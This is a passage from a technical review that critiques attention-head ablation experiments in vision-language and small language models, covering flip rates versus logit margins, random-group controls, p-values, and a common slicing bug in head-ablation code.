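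| Qwen-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In three of the five models, ablating the promoting heads selected this way flipped more answers based on the image than answers based on memory. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even 40.6% is well below the 68–96% in their main experiment, and conclude that answers based on the image are more robust. They may be right, but the main experiment alone can't establish this, because it did not look for the heads that read the colour.

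### Flips that no single head reproduces

Lietzow and colleagues also zeroed the promoting heads one at a time. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the images that flipped when the whole group was zeroed did not flip when any single head was zeroed. In PaliGemma 3B this was 35.3%, and one head, L15H7 (layer 15, head 7), accounted for 60.3% of the group's flips. They describe this as a difference in redundancy between architectures.

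Converting the percentages into numbers of images makes the pattern clearer:

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped by the whole group | 145 | 116 |
| Of these, flipped by no single head | 124 | 41 |
| Of these, flipped by at least one head | 21 | 75 |
| All images flipped by the strongest head | 20 | 71 |
| All images flipped by the second strongest head | 15 | 44 |

In PaliGemma 3B, 70 of the 71 images that L15H7 flips are among the 116 flipped by the group. The other seven heads add only five more, though one of them flips 44 by itself. So the heads mostly flip the same images. The same seems to hold in Qwen-VL 7B. If the group also flips every image that its two strongest heads flip, those two heads must have at least 14 flipped images in common.

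We would expect this overlap if some answers had small margins to begin with. Almost any loss of support would flip those answers, whichever head it came from.

### Redundancy or partial contributions

Lietzow and colleagues also report that single ablations lowered the margin of the answer from memory by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. They attribute this to each head making a partial contribution, too small to flip the answer alone. In the terms used by Chen and colleagues, such heads form an ADDER gate. The word "redundancy" instead suggests an OR gate, in which the heads can replace each other and the model loses little until several are gone.

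The heads can produce the reported figures by each contributing a little, without interacting, because additive effects on the logits can look superadditive in accuracy. For example, if 21 heads each contribute 0.2 logits to a margin of 3, ablating all 21 flips the answer even though ablating any one of them doesn't.

A simple model shows how large the share of such flips could be. Assume that head i lowers every margin by $d_i$, that these effects add, and that the intact margins are spread evenly from zero to beyond the group's total effect. The number of images a head flips is then proportional to $d_i$, and the number the group flips is proportional to the sum. The share of group flips that no single head reproduces is

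$$1 - \frac{d_{\max}}{\sum_i d_i}$$

For 21 equal heads this is 95%, higher than the 85.5% measured in Qwen-VL 7B. To match the measured figures exactly, the strongest head would have to supply 14.5% of the total effect in Qwen-VL 7B and 64.7% in PaliGemma 3B. The model also predicts that the strongest head flips every image that any other single head flips, which is close to what happened. The fit is only rough because real heads have different effects on different images. But Qwen-VL 7B and PaliGemma 3B could differ in this share even if neither has any redundancy, because one has more heads in its group and spreads the effect more evenly among them.

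None of this rules out backup. The single-head shifts mean that nothing fully compensated for the heads that produced them, but self-repair could still have hidden part of each head's contribution.

Measuring how much the margin changes when the whole group is ablated would separate these explanations. Suppose the single-head shifts in Qwen-VL 7B add up to 8 logits. If ablating the group also lowers the margin by about 8, partial contributions are enough to explain the flips. If it lowers the margin by 14, the interaction is +6, and something in the model was probably compensating for the single ablations. Lietzow and colleagues don't report this change, though the run that gave the flip rate would also have produced the logits needed to calculate it.

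The comparison is more informative image by image. Subtracting the summed shift from an image's intact margin predicts whether the group ablation should flip the model's answer. If backup matters, the group ablation should flip the answer on many images where no flip was predicted. Identifying the backup heads would then require remeasuring heads' effects with other heads already ablated, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did for the name movers.

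Even when a study reports both joint and summed effects, the comparison depends on the scale used to measure them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares the two for pairs of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and describes three heads as backups that can substitute for one another. It measures each effect as a KL divergence, which reflects how much ablation changes the model's output probabilities. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two independent heads shift the logits equally and in the same direction, their joint effect is therefore about four times either single effect, or twice the sum, so a joint KL above the sum is not by itself evidence of backup.

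### Large shifts with few flips

The flip rate can also miss a large effect. Vankadaru and DuTell measured both flips and margins when they ablated 20 heads that support the answer from the image. They selected the heads using half of the images, tested them on the other half, and compared them with 20 random groups of heads matched by layer.

| Model | Mean change in margin | Range for random groups | Answers from the image flipped | Most flipped by a random group |
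|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.60 | −0.04 to +0.20 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Idefics2 | −1.28 | −0.04 to +0.28 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | −1.04 | −0.11 to +0.12 | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| Emu3 | −2.01 | −0.22 to +0.14 | 25.2% | 6.5% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the ablation lowered the margin by 1.60 logits but flipped only three of 160 answers. In InstructBLIP-7B, it lowered the margin by about a third less but flipped more than four times as large a share of the answers. The effect on the margin in Gemma-3-27B is far outside the range for random heads, even though the ablation flipped barely more answers than ablating random heads did.

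The rule for counting flips may also affect the flip rate. In one of Vankadaru and DuTell's analyses of LLaVA-1.5, ablating 20 heads lowered the margin by 0.95 logits and flipped 1.3% of answers from the image. In another, the margin shifted by 0.88 logits and the flip rate was 10.5%. The first analysis scored complete answers, while the second used only the sign of the margin between the answers' first tokens. The two also used different samples and selected their heads separately, so the counting rule may explain only part of the difference in flip rates.

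### Conflicts other than colour

Lietzow and colleagues repeated the main experiment on WHOOPS!, a set of synthetic images that defy common sense. One shows a snowplough clearing sand, for which the answer from memory is "snow". They adapted 42 images and kept those on which a model's answers to the two questions differed, leaving 17 to 33 per model.

Lietzow and colleagues selected the heads again from scratch on WHOOPS! and recovered 66 of the 74 promoting heads found with the coloured objects, which is good evidence that most of these heads are not specific to colour. Ablating the newly selected groups flipped 38.1–59.3% of answers from memory and 3.7–14.3% of answers from the image. However, they selected and tested these groups on the same few images. Ablating the original colour groups on WHOOPS! would have been a stricter test, but they don't report doing this.

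The difference between the two flip rates was statistically significant in four models but not in LLaVA-NeXT, where eight of 21 answers from memory flipped and three of 21 answers from the image did (p = 0.227). The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which counts only images on which exactly one of the two answers flipped. Those images split eight to three, and 11 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. With 11 such images, p < 0.05 requires a split of at least ten to one.

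Lietzow and colleagues say that LLaVA-NeXT had the smallest sample, but their table lists only 17 images for PaliGemma 3B, where the difference was significant (p = 0.039). LLaVA-NeXT had a smaller gap between its flip rates, 24 percentage points compared with 47 for PaliGemma 3B. With so few images, LLaVA-NeXT's result is compatible with both a real difference of that size and no difference.

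## Groups of heads compared with random groups in three 1B models

Lietzow and colleagues did not compare their results with random heads from the same layers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, made that comparison for many groups of heads in three language models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B have 256 each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 small MLPs and sends each token to only eight of them.

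Xu used four tasks: the name-completion task from the GPT-2 small experiments, naming a year later than the one in the prompt, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and "variable binding". Variable binding means recalling the right city after a prompt such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in".

### Choosing heads by where they attend

The procedure has three steps:

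1. Score every head on an attention pattern that the task might need. For the name-mover pattern, the score is the head's attention from the last word to the correct name, divided by its attention to the repeated name. For the S-Inhibition pattern, the head must attend to the repeated name at least twice as much as to the correct one.
2. Ablate the five top-scoring heads together, replacing each head's output with its mean over the prompts.
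3. Ablate ten random groups of the same size from the same layers, leaving out the chosen heads, and compare the changes in accuracy.

Xu reports ten random groups for the first three tasks but only one random result per model for variable binding.

The labels describe only where a head attends. Wang and colleagues also checked that the name movers in GPT-2 small copy names and contribute directly to the logits, but a head can pass Xu's screen without doing either. Ablating heads with the same attention pattern can also have opposite effects in different models. When Xu ablated the heads that attend most strongly to the previous token, accuracy on the name task fell by 82 points in Pythia but rose by 6 in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE.

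### Two groups that do more damage together

In Pythia, Xu ablated the name-mover group and the S-Inhibition group separately and then together. No head is in both groups. The intact model's accuracy was 90.4%.

| Heads ablated | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Five name-mover heads | +7 |
| Five S-Inhibition heads | −33 |
| Sum of the two changes | −26 |
| All ten heads together | −53 |

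The effects of ablating each group separately sum to a loss of 26 points, but ablating both together loses 53, so the interaction between the groups is +27 points. Ablating the name-mover heads raises accuracy by 7 points when the S-Inhibition heads are intact but lowers it by 20 when they are already ablated. Ablating all ten heads changes the average logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, so on average the model gives the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

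Xu classes the name-mover heads as correlates, which have the right attention pattern but don't cause the behaviour. That description fits the intact model, but the joint ablation suggests that these heads matter once the S-Inhibition heads are ablated, so they could be backups.

Accuracy alone can't establish this, because the right name must outscore both the repeated name and every other word. The intact model already ranks the right name above the repeated name on 99.8% of prompts, so the 7-point gain must come almost entirely from prompts where its top answer was some other word.

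In an invented example where effects on the logits add, the right name has a logit of 10 and the repeated name has a logit of 6. Ablating the name-mover heads raises the repeated name's logit by 1.5, and ablating the S-Inhibition heads raises it by 3. Either ablation alone leaves the right name ahead, but both together put the repeated name ahead by 0.5. If ablating the name-mover heads also lowers the logits of other words, it can improve accuracy by itself and still reduce accuracy when the S-Inhibition heads are ablated too.

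Xu gives the logit difference only for the joint ablation, which changes it by −4.47. If the changes from ablating each group separately add up to −4.47, the two groups don't interact on that scale.

The joint ablation also has no random groups of its own to compare against. The ten heads are spread over six layers, and about 770,000 other groups have the same number of heads in each of those layers. Testing a few dozen of them would show how often ablating ten late heads does this much damage.

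The accuracies fit a serial chain, in which the late heads use information supplied by the early ones, better than they fit Xu's description of the late heads as a "functionally redundant" pathway alongside an earlier one that runs through the previous-token heads. Ablating the early heads lowers accuracy by 82 points and ablating the late heads lowers it by 53, a total of 135. Ablating both can't lower accuracy by more than the 90.4 points the model starts with, so the interaction between the pathways must be −44 or lower.

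Xu also reports that ablating "the entire late-layer set" raised accuracy by 8 points, but doesn't list the heads in that set, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the set includes the ten heads above, then ablating more heads turned a large drop in accuracy into a gain.

### Five outcomes and a ratio

Xu sorts the results into five categories:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect of any group tried for that model and task, and at least 3 times the random effect |
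| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points and at least 3 times the random effect, but another group has a larger effect |
| Correlate | The expected attention pattern, but little or no effect |
| Interferer | Ablating the group improves performance, and so does ablating its heads singly |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the random groups, and no more than twice their effect |

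These categories are more informative than "circuit" or "no circuit" because they include heads whose removal helps. However, they don't cover effects between 2 and 3 times the random effect, and Xu doesn't always follow them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for the name task.

| Model and group | Chosen heads | Random groups (mean ± standard deviation) | Ratio | Distance in standard deviations |
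|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, name-mover | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | – | 1.1 |
| Pythia, S-Inhibition | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMo, name-mover | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, S-Inhibition | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMoE, name-mover | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| OLMoE, S-Inhibition | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | – | 0.9 |

Xu lists OLMo's name-mover group as a secondary cause, marked "partial". But ablating this group has only 1.8 times the effect of ablating random groups, a difference of less than one standard deviation, so the result is null under the stated rule.

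The ratios also make some results look more different than they are. The ratio is 34 for OLMoE's name-mover group and 7.4 for Pythia's S-Inhibition group, but measured in standard deviations, Pythia's group is slightly further from its random groups. The ratio of 34 comes from dividing by 0.5 points, an average over ten random groups with a standard error of about 1.6. If the true average were 2 points, the ratio would be 9.

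OLMo's S-Inhibition heads had an "infinite" ratio when compared with only one random group, because ablating that group happened to raise accuracy by 5 points. With ten random groups, the ratio fell to 4.8, but the list of categories still gives it as infinite.

### Checking group effects against sums

Xu recommends ablating heads individually as well as in groups, and writes that a group's effect is "approximately the sum of individual effects". The variable-binding results provide a way to check this claim.

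| Model | Changes from single heads (points) | Sum | Change from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | five gains of 13 to 23 | +75 to +105 | +37.4 |
| OLMo 1B | −17, −10, −6, +0.4, +13 | −19.6 | −26.6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | five changes from −3 to +1.2 | −10.8 to +1.8 | −9.2 |

For Pythia and OLMoE, Xu gives only the smallest and largest changes, so the table shows the range of possible sums. The claim is clearly wrong for Pythia, where the group's gain is at most half the summed gain. The accuracy scale is part of the reason. Pythia starts at 49.0%, so no ablation could raise its accuracy by more than 51 points, and one ablation can't fix a prompt that another has already fixed.

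In OLMo, the joint loss is about a third larger than the sum. The OLMoE figures are compatible with the claim but too vague to test it.

Another experiment by Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, contradicts the claim more strongly. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text. Ablating four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, a total of 36.6. Ablating all four together lowered it by 69.2 points.

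### Heads whose removal helps

The Pythia variable-binding result is the study's one clear case of interferers. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4% when Xu ablated the five heads that attended most to the relevant city. Four of them were mainly attention sinks, heads that give much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Xu suggests that these heads add a signal to the residual stream that competes with the answer, and that ablation removes this signal.

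That explanation depends on the type of ablation, because mean ablation preserves any signal a head adds equally on every prompt. Xu describes the method as mean ablation, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which introduced the procedure, zeroes the heads. If the experiment did use means, the gain must come from the part of the heads' output that varies between prompts.

Excluding sink heads from the selection worked in Pythia, where ablating the resulting group lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where ablating the five heads chosen after filtering lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. All five of OLMo's original heads were sinks, but ablating three of them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points. A head can therefore attend mostly to the first token and still do something useful with the rest of its attention.

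### Random heads from early and late layers

On the sequence-continuation task, all five of OLMo's chosen heads were in layer 0. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But ablating random groups from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so most of the drop isn't specific to the chosen heads.

Heads in layer 0 process the tokens first, and every later layer builds on their output. In a small four-layer transformer, *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found that zeroing any one layer-0 head after training raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. A random group from such a layer is not a neutral comparison, because if both ablations badly damage the input to later layers, their similar effects are weak evidence about whether one group also has a special role. In the OLMo comparison, accuracy also can't fall below zero, which may hide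 part of the chosen heads' effect.

Xu attributes the large variation between random groups to layer 0, but this can't be the whole explanation. Pythia's chosen heads for this task were in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and random groups from those layers still had effects ranging from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1, with an average loss of 21.0.

A single critical head could produce this pattern. Each of those layers has seven heads outside the chosen group, so a random group has a one in seven chance of including any particular one. Most random groups would therefore miss the critical head and show little effect, but the few that included it would show a very large one. The chance that ten draws all miss it is still 21%. Xu's first random group in Pythia caused a loss of only 3.4 points, so the 38-point loss from the chosen heads was 11 times as large. The ratio fell to 1.8 when the random-group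 loss was averaged over ten groups.

Random groups from later layers can have the opposite problem. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found no attention sinks in the first two layers of any of the three models, but in OLMo's other 14 layers, 207 of the 224 heads were sinks. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) explains that a sink head's output can be close to zero if the first token's value vector is close to zero. A random group from these layers may therefore consist largely of idle heads, so the chosen heads can easily have a larger effect. On the later-year task, ablating Pythia's chosen heads reduced performance by 69 points, while ablating random groups from the same layers, all between 4 and 11, had almost no effect.

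Matching by layer can therefore be too strict in early layers and too lenient in later ones. It would help to also match heads on another property, such as how much their output varies between prompts.

Layer 0 isn't always a poor source of controls, though. The four codeword heads in the 51-million-parameter model were all in layer 0, and ablating four other heads from that layer changed accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.7%. The layer was important, since ablating all 16 of its heads raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96, but the other heads weren't important for retrieving the codeword.

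One random group can be too few for a reliable comparison. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablating one random group raised Pythia's accuracy on repeated random tokens from about 4% to 36%. Across eight more groups, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. Xu recommends testing at least five random groups when one has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough otherwise. But this rule would miss cases where the first group happens to have little effect and others would have a large one.

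### Accuracy can hold while the margin collapses

Ablating OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads changed its accuracy on the name task by less than one point, but reduced the average logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. The intact model ranked the right name above the repeated one on 99.6% of prompts but chose it on only 58.6%. When it was wrong, it almost always chose a word that was neither name, so the logit difference could shrink a great deal without affecting accuracy.

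OLMo showed a similar pattern on the later-year task. Ablating the chosen heads lowered the average logit gap between valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5.0, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Xu concludes that some heads in these models influence how strongly the model prefers an answer without deciding which answer wins. A simpler explanation is that the heads affect the choice, but the winning answer's margin is large enough that it still wins without them. Ablating these heads together with another group could distinguish the two explanations. In Pythia, ablating the S-Inhibition heads did far more damage when the name-mover heads had already been ablated.

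### Groups found by clustering

In a second study of group ablation, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) looked for heads that become focused on the same inputs, without starting from a target attention pattern. For each of 2,000 sequences, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position and marked the head as focused if this weight was above that head's median. Xu then fitted a model to predict each head's state from the states of all the others, and clustered heads that strongly predicted one another.

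Heads can be focused on the same inputs without contributing to the same behaviour, so Xu tested one cluster in each case by zeroing its heads. A cluster passes if it meets these conditions:

- The loss rises, accuracy falls and the raw logit of the correct token falls.
- At least one of the three measures has a z-score above about 1.8, ignoring the sign.
- No more than one of five random groups raises the loss by as much.

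The z-score is the distance from the average random effect, in standard deviations of the random effects:

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{cluster}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

Xu used two kinds of text. Below, "repeated tokens" means random tokens in which a pair occurs once and its first token then appears again, so an induction head could predict the second.

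| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Random groups | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, correct logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, repeated tokens | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 | pass |
| Pythia, repeated tokens | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | +2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 | weak pass |
| OLMo, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | pass |
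| Pythia, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | +1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 | fail |

The OLMoE row covers the 637 sequences on which Xu found that model's cluster. Xu calls the 1.8 cutoff a heuristic minimum and says every passing cluster has at least one z-score with an absolute value above 5. In the table, neither cluster tested on repeated tokens has one. Two of the four passes depend on the cutoff being this low.

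### A pass with 1% accuracy

OLMo's cluster on repeated tokens barely passes on loss, with a z-score of 1.83. The intact model got only 20 of 2,000 sequences right (1%), and ablation reduced that to five.

Judged by its loss, the model was also hardly doing the task before ablation. Its loss was 9.47, worse than the 9.20 (ln 9,900) it would have got by guessing evenly among the 9,900 possible tokens. It was still right far more often than chance, so it had some ability that ablation could remove. But the rise in loss to 11.33 mostly reflects the model giving even lower probability to the correct tokens in sequences it was already getting wrong.

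Xu also ablated all 16 heads in layer 0, as an upper bound on the damage. This raised the loss by 1.78, slightly less than the 1.85 from ablating the cluster alone. Xu concludes that the five heads in the cluster provide almost all of the layer's contribution to the task and that the other 11 contribute almost nothing or are redundant. The 11 can't all contribute nothing, since ablating random groups of five of them raised the loss by 0.60 on average. Accuracy and the correct token's logit were also slightly higher with all 16 heads ablated than with only the cluster ablated, so ablating the whole layer doesn't set an upper bound.

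These are the same five heads (0, 1, 2, 10 and 13) whose ablation destroyed OLMo's ability to continue a sequence. Two different selection methods found them, which suggests that they behave alike. But ablating them damages performance on at least two quite different tasks, so they may well do general processing that many tasks need, and neither experiment establishes a circuit specific to induction.

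### What five random groups can show

If a cluster were no different from a random group, it would have a one in six chance of doing more damage than five random groups. More generally, if b of w random groups do at least as much damage as the cluster, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows for tests of this kind. With five controls, p can't go below 0.167. Xu's rule also allows one of the five to match the cluster, which gives p = 0.33. The ten random groups in the attention-pattern study can't give a p-value below 0.09, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05.

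Xu reports the share of controls that match a cluster as "0/5". Reading this count as a probability of zero would be the mistake that *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against. Huang (2026) used 1,000 random draws and held-out data in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, and so could report p = 0.001 for a group of five heads.

The z-score can indicate stronger evidence than a simple ranking, but only by assuming something about the distribution of random effects. If they follow a normal distribution, a z-score of 1.83 would usually mean a one-sided p-value of 0.034. That calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as known, when both come from five values. Researchers who compare one patient with a few controls face the same problem. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person with synaesthesia, uses a modified t-test because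 z-scores from small samples exaggerate how unusual a case is. For n controls, the correction is

$$t = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For OLMo's cluster, this gives t = 1.67 with 4 degrees of freedom and a one-sided p-value of about 0.085. The z-score of −2.68 for the correct token's logit gives about 0.035. This is some evidence that the cluster differs from other layer-0 heads, but not much, especially with three measures to choose from. And the normal distribution is itself doubtful, given how uneven the effects of random groups were in Pythia.

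The five random groups for Pythia's 25-head cluster were also very similar to each other, so ablating them was close to repeating the same ablation five times. The cluster's seven layers have 56 heads, which leaves 31 outside the cluster to draw from. Each random group of 25 omits six of those, and any two groups share at least 19 heads.

The clusters found on natural text have very large z-scores, but the comparison is less fair. All ten heads in OLMo's cluster are in the first two layers, whereas the general procedure draws random heads from anywhere outside the cluster. On average, fewer than one in ten of those random heads would come from the first two layers, and most of the rest would be sinks. The z-score of 36.4 may therefore partly reflect the difference between early and late heads. Xu points out that it also depends heavily on how little the random effects vary, since the increase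 in loss is smaller than the 1.85 that produced a z-score of only 1.83.

### Three logits lower with almost the same loss

Ablating Pythia's cluster on natural text lowered the correct token's logit from 12.19 to 9.19 (z-score −52.5) but raised the loss by only 0.05 (z-score 1.95). Xu takes this as a sign of redundancy, with later layers rebuilding most of what the cluster contributed.

The arithmetic suggests a less interesting explanation. The loss on a token is

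$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token j. The first term measures the overall level of the logits. If the correct logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, this term must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop was therefore a fall in the general level of the logits, and a shift common to all tokens doesn't affect the predictions.

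Xu describes the 3.00 as a drop in the correct token's log-probability. But the loss is the negative of that log-probability, so the log-probability fell by only 0.05.

Accuracy is better evidence than loss that this cluster matters. Ablating the cluster cut accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1%, well outside the range of the random groups. The loss could stay almost constant because ablation can also make the model less confident when it is wrong, which lowers the loss. All five random groups appear to have had some of this effect, since ablating a random group lowered the loss by 0.24 on average.

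OLMo's natural-text cluster does better on this check. Ablating it lowered the correct logit by 4.88. A fall in the general level of the logits accounted for 3.44 of that, but the loss still rose by 1.44 and accuracy dropped from 27.8% to 10.4%. The cluster clearly matters, although comparing it with other heads from the first two layers would still be useful.

### A cluster whose removal improves the loss

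Xu clustered OLMoE's heads across all the natural text and found almost no structure that matched known types of head. Xu then divided the sequences into four sets by which experts the model used, and found a recognisable structure in one set, which contained 637 sequences. Ten random divisions of the text all gave weaker matches, so the pattern was probably real.

Zeroing a 22-head cluster from this set lowered the loss by 0.65 on the same 637 sequences and by 1.25 on the other 1,363. Zeroing random groups also lowered the loss, but by much less. The cluster fails because the rule requires the loss to rise, and Xu concludes that the cluster's heads mostly add noise.

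The other measures are less clear. On the 637 sequences, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, about as much as with random groups, and the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. Xu calls the logit's fall a change in the wrong direction, but under the stated rule it counts as damage, as it did for Pythia. Xu also recommends treating the correct token's logit as the main measure, which would make ablating this cluster look harmful.

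Loss and accuracy are more reliable here, and together they suggest that the ablation changed the model's confidence more than its choice of answer. Xu could test this by multiplying all the logits by one constant, fitted on held-out text, and comparing the losses again with and without the cluster. If the improvement disappeared, the original model was probably just overconfident. If it remained, the heads would be making the predictions worse in some other way.

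## Five copying heads and a specificity test that failed

Huang's p-value of 0.001 came from a study of five heads that help GPT-2 small copy text. The study used 1,000 random draws and held-out data, which are stronger controls than Xu's five or ten random groups. But Huang ablated the heads only one at a time, so the results don't show what happens when all five are ablated together.

### Zeroing the wrong slice

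Huang begins by describing a coding error that makes an ablation remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at every token position. The layer stacks these into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream. To ablate a head, a researcher should zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication, but the faulty code zeroes a slice of 64 numbers afterwards.

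Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the algebra that explains why this matters. They split the output matrix into one block per head:

$$W_O\, r = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

Here $r^h$ is head h's 64 numbers and $W_O^h$ is the block that multiplies them. Each block spreads its head's numbers over all 768 coordinates of the stream, so after the multiplication no slice belongs to a single head. Zeroing a slice at that point removes 64 coordinates of every head's output and leaves the other 704 coordinates of the target head's output intact.

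In an invented layer with two heads and a residual stream of two coordinates, head A writes (2, 6) and head B writes (2, 1), so the layer adds (4, 7). Correctly ablating A leaves (2, 1). Zeroing the first coordinate of the total instead leaves (0, 7), which still contains most of A's output and has lost part of B's.

The mistake is easy to make because both vectors have 768 numbers, so code that cuts the vector into 12 slices and zeroes one runs without an error in either place. *The Hook System*, a documentation page for TransformerLens, a library used to read and edit activations, has a recipe that zeroes a head in the right place, before the output matrix. In the forum thread *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a user posts code that instead cuts the attention layer's final output into "heads" and zeroes one. The discussion is about the order in which pieces of code run, and nobody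 mentions the slicing.

Huang scored all 144 heads on the copying task with both methods. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and the methods' top five heads did not overlap. The same happened in DistilGPT2, a 72-head model trained to imitate GPT-2, where the correlation was 0.001. The correlations are the stronger evidence, because two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share none of their top five 84% of the time.

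A ranking from the wrong method might still look convincing, because some coordinates of the stream matter much more than others. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the two coordinates with the largest activations in GPT-2 small are 138 and 447, and deleting both throughout the model removed 57.5% of its gain from repeated text. These coordinates fall in slices 2 and 6, counting from zero. The wrong method could therefore give high scores to heads numbered 2 and 6 in several layers, whatever those heads do.

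### Accuracies of 0% and 99.5%

Huang used two tasks, copying and arithmetic, with 200 examples of each. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic.

The model's accuracy on the arithmetic task was zero, so no ablation could lower it, and ablating any head would have seemed harmless. On the copying task, ablating a head could halve the probability of the right token on every prompt and still leave accuracy at 99.5%. Huang therefore measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right token, which can change at any level of accuracy.

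That solves the measurement problem for arithmetic, but the numbers are still hard to interpret. DistilGPT2 also got no arithmetic right, and its average log-probability for the correct answer was −7.38 nats, a probability of about 0.06%. The model had no arithmetic ability to damage, so an ablation that halves that probability may only have made the model less likely to produce a number.

The ceiling partly affects log-probability too. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a margin of 4 logits, and each of five heads contributes 1 logit to it. Ablating one head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.03 nats, so the summed effect is 0.15. Ablating all five lowers it by 1.30. The heads' contributions are additive in logits, but the joint effect on log-probability is more than eight times the sum, because log-probability barely changes with the margin when the model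 is confident. Any joint ablation experiment on a task this easy should also record the logit difference.

### What the 0.412 nats measures

Huang split the examples into discovery and held-out data. Using only the discovery data, Huang ranked the heads by the damage from correctly zeroing each one and chose the top five. On the held-out data, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right token by 0.412 nats on average, a fall of about a third in its probability.

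The heads ranked almost the same by effect on the discovery and held-out data (rank correlation 0.974), so the choice of heads does not come from noise in the examples.

Huang then compared the 0.412 with two sets of 1,000 control draws, one from anywhere in the model and one from the same layers as the chosen heads. The p-value was 0.001 for both, the lowest that 1,000 draws can give, so no control draw did as well as the five heads.

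The test was almost certain to pass because the ranking of heads is so stable. The controls are also averages of single-head effects, and no set of five heads can have a higher average than the five with the largest effects. If the top five on the discovery data are still the top five on the held-out data, the p-value has to be 0.001, however small the effects are. The result confirms that these heads reliably matter more than others when ablated one at a time, which the rank correlation had already shown.

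### The missing joint run

If five heads have an average single-head effect of 0.412 nats, their effects sum to 2.06 nats. Ablating all five together could have an effect close to that of the strongest head alone if they form a serial chain, or much larger than 2.06 nats if they compensate for each other's loss.

The average also doesn't show how the effects are distributed across the heads. It would be 0.412 if all five heads had effects of 0.412, or if one had an effect of 1.6 and the other four had effects of 0.115 each.

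Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which usually change one component at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory ones, which change many at once to test a proposed circuit. Huang's experiment is exploratory by this distinction, although it uses held-out data, a precaution people associate with confirmation. It identifies five candidate heads but does not test whether copying depends on them as a group.

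The main run needed is to zero all five heads in the same pass on the held-out examples and compare the damage with 2.06 nats. The controls would also have to be joint ablations. Each kind of control would need 1,000 new runs, because averages of single-head effects could no longer be used. At the speed *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports for GPT-2 small, 1,000 runs on 100 prompts of similar length would take less than a minute. Another 25 runs would cover every remaining subset of the five heads and show which heads interact.

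Joint controls matter especially here because four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers. Xu found that ablating random groups of layer-0 heads together can also be very destructive in 1B models. Huang's layer-matched controls couldn't reveal this because they too were ablated one at a time.

### Joint ablations of other copying heads

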